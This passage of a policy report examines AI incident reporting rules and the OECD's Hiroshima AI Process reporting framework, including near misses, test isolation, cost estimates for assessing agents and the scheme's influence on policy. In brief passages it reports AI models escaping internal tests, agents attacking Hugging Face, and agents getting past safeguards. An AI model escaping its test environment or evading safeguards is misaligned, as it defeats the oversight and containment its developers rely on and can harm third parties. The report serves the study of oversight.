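Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would require developers to also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. A rule limited to crashes would not have covered the United Airlines crew's near miss in 1974. In the Hugging Face incident, the models escaped during an internal test.

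To help establish what happened in an incident, GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Better tracing might have shortened the five days in which the public did not know whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. An investigator who arrives a month later cannot reconstruct what an agent did if the developer has deleted the logs.

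The last two recommendations are about learning from failures. Governments would test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. They would also require developers to plan fixes, and would check that developers make those fixes and ensure that other companies hear the lessons.

A company could abuse a safe harbour by taking reckless risks and then reporting promptly to avoid a penalty. The FAA's conditions are a reasonable model, since they exclude deliberate violations, accidents and people with a recent record of violations. Under similar conditions, a developer could get protection for an honest configuration error but not for ignoring its own engineers' warnings.

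Near misses would be harder to define for AI than for aircraft. An agent might try to open a forbidden web page thousands of times a day and fail every time. Officials would get too many reports to handle if every attempt counted, but they might miss the first signs of an escape if none did. One option is to require a report when an agent gets past at least one safeguard, even if another stops it.

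California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so poor monitoring can also delay a report or prevent it. The two months that OpenAI took to identify the Australian breach would not have counted toward such a deadline.

### Which design suits which question

The isolation of test environments, which failed in several of the 2026 incidents, raises questions that call for different kinds of report.

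| Question | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does a particular company say it does to isolate its tests? | A public report under its own name | It may be vague or untrue |
| How many large developers isolate every dangerous test? | Compulsory answers to the same precise question | It leaves out developers that the law does not cover |
| Why did a model escape? | A confidential account from staff, or an independent investigation | It cannot show how often this happens |
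| How often do models escape? | Compulsory reports of escapes and near misses, plus the number of tests | Developers may not notice every escape |
| How can a small firm isolate its agents cheaply? | A detailed voluntary report from a similar firm | The firm may not be typical |

The number of tests is easy to overlook when comparing developers' incidents. A developer with ten escapes in 1,000 tests has a worse record than one with 20 in 100,000, but a count of incidents alone would make the second look worse. None of the incident reporting rules described here is known to require developers to report how many tests they ran.

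For the second question, a government could also ask developers for confidential answers and publish only the total. Developers might answer more candidly, and the OECD could combine totals from several countries, as it does for tax. A combined total would hide individual companies better than a national one, but only slightly while so many leading developers are American. If answering remained voluntary, the total would still leave out companies unwilling to answer even in confidence.

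## How have the reports influenced policy so far?

The reports have most clearly affected the scheme itself, whose questionnaire the OECD rewrote after the first year. Ministers have praised the scheme, and an OECD official described some of its results at a G7 side event. But there is no documented case of a government changing a law, guideline or purchasing rule because of information in the reports.

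The OECD published its first full review only in September 2025, and most laws take longer to prepare than the time since then. Influence can also be hard to trace, since an official may read a report and change a draft without mentioning the report. The table shows what would count as evidence at each level.

| Level of influence | Evidence needed | Best documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite the analysis | A speech or policy document that refers to a finding | A senior OECD official's remarks at a G7 side event in 2026 |
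| The OECD changes the scheme | A new question or rule that addresses a known problem | Version 2.0 |
| A government changes its own rules | A law, guideline or purchasing rule that credits a finding | None known |

### From the Secretariat to governments

The Secretariat's most direct route to ministers is the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group, whose officials asked the OECD to monitor the Code. Within the OECD, governments discuss AI in the Digital Policy Committee and its Working Party on AI Governance.

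Some people belong to several of these groups. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, an account of an event in November 2025, mentions that Yoichi Iida chairs the Digital Policy Committee and advises Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Miho Naganuma of NEC, which had filed a report, had recently presented industry's views to the committee. Through such contacts, a government can hear what a company learned from reporting without any public record of the exchange.

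The reports can also reach policymakers more widely through the HAIP Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. By then, 38 companies and international organisations had joined its Partners Community. In its *Action Plan 2026*, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) promised that the OECD, Japan and Thailand would lead workshops on the reporting framework. Japan and Singapore will compare the Code with the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Fayston, the Korean preparatory school, plans a paper on how the questionnaire fits the way schools govern themselves.

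These projects could bring the questionnaire's concepts into national guidance. However, the plan contains no findings from the reports, and most of the companies' entries describe their own training courses, websites and publications.

The OECD also hosted a session in New Delhi in February 2026 on aligning national policies with shared expectations for transparency, according to its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Its co-hosts were Japan's communications ministry and two companies that had filed reports, Infosys and Microsoft.

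### What G7 ministers wrote

In a declaration, the G7's digital ministers recognised the reporting framework's role in building users' trust (G7, 2025). On 29 May 2026, they commended the revised framework and called it a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent (G7, 2026). The OECD had launched the revised framework, version 2.0, only the day before, so no one had yet published answers to its questionnaire.

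The 2026 declaration mentions "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the scheme but cites no finding about what companies do, even on subjects where the OECD had one. For example, the ministers planned further expert talks on detecting AI-generated content but did not mention the OECD's 2025 finding that few companies used watermarks and similar tools.

They also wrote that governments can speed up their own use of AI through procurement guidelines, but did not link these guidelines to the reports. Four months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had suggested that governments could count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts. No government is known to have adopted such a rule.

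The most promising passage for the scheme is a plan for talks on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The talks are to include the OECD and an international network of government bodies that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The Secretariat could contribute a good deal, since it has seen how differently organisations answer the same question. Japan's priority at the meeting was wider participation. State Minister Horiuchi wanted to use the revised questionnaire to attract more organisations and to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

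The OECD cited its own analysis at the Tech7, a technology industry event held around the ministers' meeting. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade press, quotes the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki. He said companies are increasingly formalising their risk management, governance and internal controls, but the OECD also saw large differences in maturity.

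### How the questionnaire changed

Three groups had published recommendations before version 2.0: the OECD, the Tokyo researchers led by Ema, and Bogen and colleagues. The table compares their main proposals with what the OECD did.

| Proposal | Made by | Result in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Combine fixed options with written answers | OECD, Bogen and colleagues | Adopted for several questions |
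| Adapt questions to developers and deployers | All three | Partly adopted, with one form that marks which roles each question suits |
| Keep up with new technology such as agents | OECD | Adopted |
| Ask who makes decisions about high risks | Bogen and colleagues | Adopted |
| Define terms consistently | OECD | Incomplete, since "independent" testing has no definition |
| Separate existing measures from planned ones | Ema and colleagues, Bogen and colleagues | Mostly left out |
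| State the report's intended audience | Bogen and colleagues | Left out |
| Disclose which parts an auditor has checked | Bogen and colleagues | Left out |
| Let readers filter reports by role and size | Bogen and colleagues | Not available by the end of November 2026 |
| Admit organisations from all Friends Group countries | Bogen and colleagues | Not in the rules for the pilot |

The OECD mostly adopted proposals that make a report easier to write or its answers easier to count. It left out most of the proposals that would help readers judge how far to trust a report. The OECD wanted more small firms to take part, which may explain these choices, since a question about audits could discourage a firm that has never had one.

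Participants in the 2024 pilot found the term "unreasonable risk" ambiguous, and Naohiro Furukawa of the Japanese company ABEJA still had trouble with it when he filled in version 1, as Tokyo College reports. In version 2.0 the OECD asks each organisation how it sets the threshold for such risks. The answers are more informative, but two organisations can still mean different things by the term.

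A match in the table does not prove that a proposal caused a change. The evidence of influence is strongest for the OECD's own proposals, since the same organisation wrote them and then revised the form. Its stated reasons for the update, such as simpler reporting, also match those proposals.

The case that Bogen and colleagues influenced version 2.0 is weaker. They published their study on 21 January 2026, and the OECD was already inviting organisations to test the new version in March. The study may have affected the final wording, but the OECD had probably settled the main design before it came out. Several of the study's proposals also repeat what companies had told the OECD in 2024 and 2025, so the study and the OECD may both have been responding to the same complaints. The OECD could settle the question by publishing the comments it received on the draft and its response to each, as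 many regulators do after a consultation.

Most of the changes came from companies' experience of filling in the form rather than from what the reports revealed about how they manage risks. The new question about accountability may be an exception, because the first reports revealed so little on the subject.

### The OECD's guidance on due diligence

The OECD had an obvious opportunity to use the findings in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence here means identifying harm that a company or its business partners may cause, acting to prevent it, and accounting for what the company did. The OECD (2026) wrote the voluntary guidance for multinational companies that supply, build or use AI. Its six steps range from adopting policies to remedying harm.

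For each step, a table lists related provisions in other frameworks, so that a company can reuse work it has already done. The table for the first step covers 18 frameworks, including the Hiroshima Code and its reporting framework. The references are to actions in the Code, such as the fifth, on governance policies. The Code is missing from the table for the sixth step, remedying harm.

Some of the OECD's practical advice closely resembles the Code. The OECD suggests that companies protect model weights, run a programme to detect insider threats, and publish what their systems can do and which uses are inappropriate. The G7 had put all of this in the Code in 2023, before any company had reported.

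There is no sign that the OECD used the reports themselves. It says the practical examples in its guidance draw on leading frameworks, desk research and expert consultations. The reference list includes the Code but not the OECD's 2025 review of the reports, which came out four months before the committees approved the text. Staff may have read the reports as part of their desk research, or the guidance may have been nearly finished by September. Either way, readers cannot trace any of the advice to a practice that a company reported.

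Such a link would have been useful. For example, the guidance recommends setting thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and a company might find this easier if it could see how a similar firm had done so. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch calls the guidance a useful resource but is disappointed that it fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. Company reports would probably not have identified these risks either, since companies have little reason to volunteer the harms they might cause.

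### Japan's AI law and guidelines

Japan is the most likely place for the reports to have influenced national policy. It started the Hiroshima process, has supplied more reports than most countries, and was writing its AI rules when the first reports appeared. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect in September.

The reports almost certainly did not influence the Act, because the first ones came out only weeks before it passed. The OECD's review of them appeared in the month the Act took full effect. The reports could have influenced the national AI plan and guidelines that followed, which the government was still preparing in November 2025.

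Takahiro Sumitomo of Japan's Cabinet Office thanked Ema, who had led the interviews with reporting companies, for her central role in the expert discussions on the plan and guidelines. She could easily have passed on what she had learned from the interviews, but in Tokyo College's account of their remarks, neither she nor Sumitomo attributes any provision to the reports.

The law's influence on companies that report is clearer than the reports' influence on the law. Ema explained that a HAIP report does not count as compliance with the Act but can help a company work out what it may have to disclose. NEC had taken part since the 2024 pilot, partly because it expected the discussions to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included from the start.

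### The claimed fit with the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the reports cannot have influenced the original text. A more modest claim is that the questionnaire and EU law overlap enough to save companies work. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 relate to requirements in the AI Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU requirement.

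By CeSIA's count, 80% of the questions touch on EU rules, and 58% of those align at least partially with EU requirements. That is 46% of all questions (0.80 × 0.58), or about 14 if CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions. The other questions that touch on EU rules presumably align only weakly.

CeSIA also measured the overlap in only one direction. Suppose a law has 100 requirements, and eight of a questionnaire's ten questions each cover a different one. The law covers 80% of the questionnaire, but the questionnaire covers only 8% of the law. CeSIA's figure therefore suggests that a company that complies with EU law has much of the material for a HAIP report, but it does not show that a company with a HAIP report is close to complying with EU law.

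Ségerie and Salter recommend that HAIP reports reuse evidence prepared for the EU, and they write that the scheme can complement EU regulation without replacing it. Their comparison covers the questions, not the answers, so it provides no evidence that EU officials have used the answers.

### Should governments require system-level assessment of agents?

The OECD found that eight of 26 organisations assess the whole system around an AI agent. This finding is of some help to a legislator who is considering making such assessments compulsory.

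The reports give a rough idea of current practice. At least eight of the reporting organisations already do something similar, and up to 18 might have to start. The share already doing so may well be lower among organisations that did not volunteer a report.

The firm with fewer than ten employees shows that basic assessment is feasible, but it may have only a few tools to check. An organisation with agent features in thousands of product releases might find it impractical to review each one separately.

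The OECD's 31% figure is of limited help in estimating the likely burden. Suppose a country has 10,000 organisations with five agents each, and an assessment takes 20 hours at €100 an hour, or €2,000. Assessing every agent would cost €100 million. If 31% of organisations already do it, the new cost is €69 million, and if only 10% do, it is €90 million, so a large error in the OECD's share would change the new cost by about 30%. If an assessment could take from five to 50 hours, the cost could vary tenfold. A legislator should find out how long assessments take before refining the estimate of how many organisations do them, but the OECD's findings on agents don't include hours or costs.

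The legislator would also need evidence of harm. In the example, if agents cause €300 million of damage a year at organisations that do not assess them, the rule would have to prevent 23% of that damage to cover its €69 million cost. Estimating the damage requires incident reports and the number of agents in use. The incidents of 2026 suggest what to look for. For example, testing the model alone would not have found the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents.

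Expert opinion supports the same conclusion. According to IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026), the latest International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, found that the most pressing risks may come from the systems companies build around models. IBM's Francesca Rossi adds that failures now tend to occur between components. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the incidents support it.

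None of this shows that the assessments work. To find out, researchers could have some teams test only the models and others examine the whole systems, then compare how many planted weaknesses each group finds. It would be especially useful to know whether a cheap review finds most of the serious weaknesses, because small firms could then meet the requirement.

A rule would also need careful wording, because "agent" is a broad term. The OECD's due diligence guidance suggests limiting the burden by using a short questionnaire for every new AI system, then thoroughly reviewing only those with signs of high risk. If one agent in five needed the thorough review, the €69 million in the example would fall to about €14 million, plus the cost of the questionnaires.

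On this evidence, a government could reasonably publish guidance now and require assessments for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move money or change medical records. Requiring them for all agents would be hard to justify without better figures on cost and effectiveness.

Singapore has already chosen guidance, with its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishing a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. HackerNoon's *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (2026) lists the framework's five types of risk: mistaken actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Several of these risks depend on what an agent can access. The authority is also inviting members of the Friends Group to suggest real cases that could be added to the framework. If the small firm's method were added, it would be the first reported practice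 known to have entered a government guideline.

### Fewer duplicate rules, or a substitute for rules?

Business groups support voluntary reporting largely because they hope it will reduce duplication. A company that sells AI in ten countries may have to describe the same safety test in ten formats, under ten definitions of risk. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls the scheme a promising potential tool for coherent global governance and common expectations of transparency. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman of Salesforce goes further and describes fragmented rules as the real threat, though she still wants governments to play an active role.

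The OECD's science and technology director, Jerry Sheehan, has said that voluntary reporting can help reduce regulatory fragmentation, according to Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

Duplicate reporting burdens small firms most. A common questionnaire reduces that burden only if governments accept the answers in place of their own forms, or at least copy the questions. No government is known to accept a HAIP report as compliance with its law. Until one does, a company that files a report has one more document to write, although it can reuse material.

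Critics of voluntary schemes worry that governments will accept the reports too readily. A minister under pressure to regulate could point to dozens of published reports and conclude that the industry is already managing the risks. The public would be much worse off if unverified, voluntary reports replaced binding rules. Bogen and colleagues think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure thorough risk management. At the Tokyo event, Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that whichever company comes to dominate AI would necessarily follow rules others had agreed on.

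So far there is little evidence of such substitution. California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding rules for AI developers since the scheme began, and the EU has kept its own. The risk is probably greater in countries that have no AI law and want an easier alternative. In 2023 the G7 presented the Code as something for companies to follow while governments developed more lasting rules, but its ministers did not repeat this in 2026.

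Business groups and critics could both get much of what they want if governments made a few important questions compulsory and used the same wording as the OECD. Companies could write one answer for several countries, and regulators could penalise false answers. The OECD would have to make its questions more precise first, because regulators cannot fairly fine a company over an undefined term.

### Writing for a future regulator

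The OECD found that some organisations used reporting for "regulatory readiness", and companies told the Tokyo researchers that they hoped to influence future rules. Several companies have also helped to shape the questions, including NEC, which took part in the 2024 pilot, and Salesforce, which contributed to version 2.0.

This gives companies a reason to describe their practices selectively. A company that already pays for expensive outside tests may present them as normal, hoping a new law will impose the same cost on its competitors. One that runs only cheap internal tests may call them good practice, hoping the law will require nothing more. Both reports could be accurate. But if an official turned the most commonly reported practice into a legal minimum, the companies that volunteered would in effect have set the standard for everyone else.

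Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers use their answers. This would encourage companies to report and would probably improve their answers on subjects they are happy to discuss, but it would also give them more reason to tailor their answers to the regulator. To guard against this, an official who wants to rely on a reported practice could ask for records made before the government announced its plans, such as dated test results or minutes of release decisions, and could ask companies that never filed a report about their own practices.
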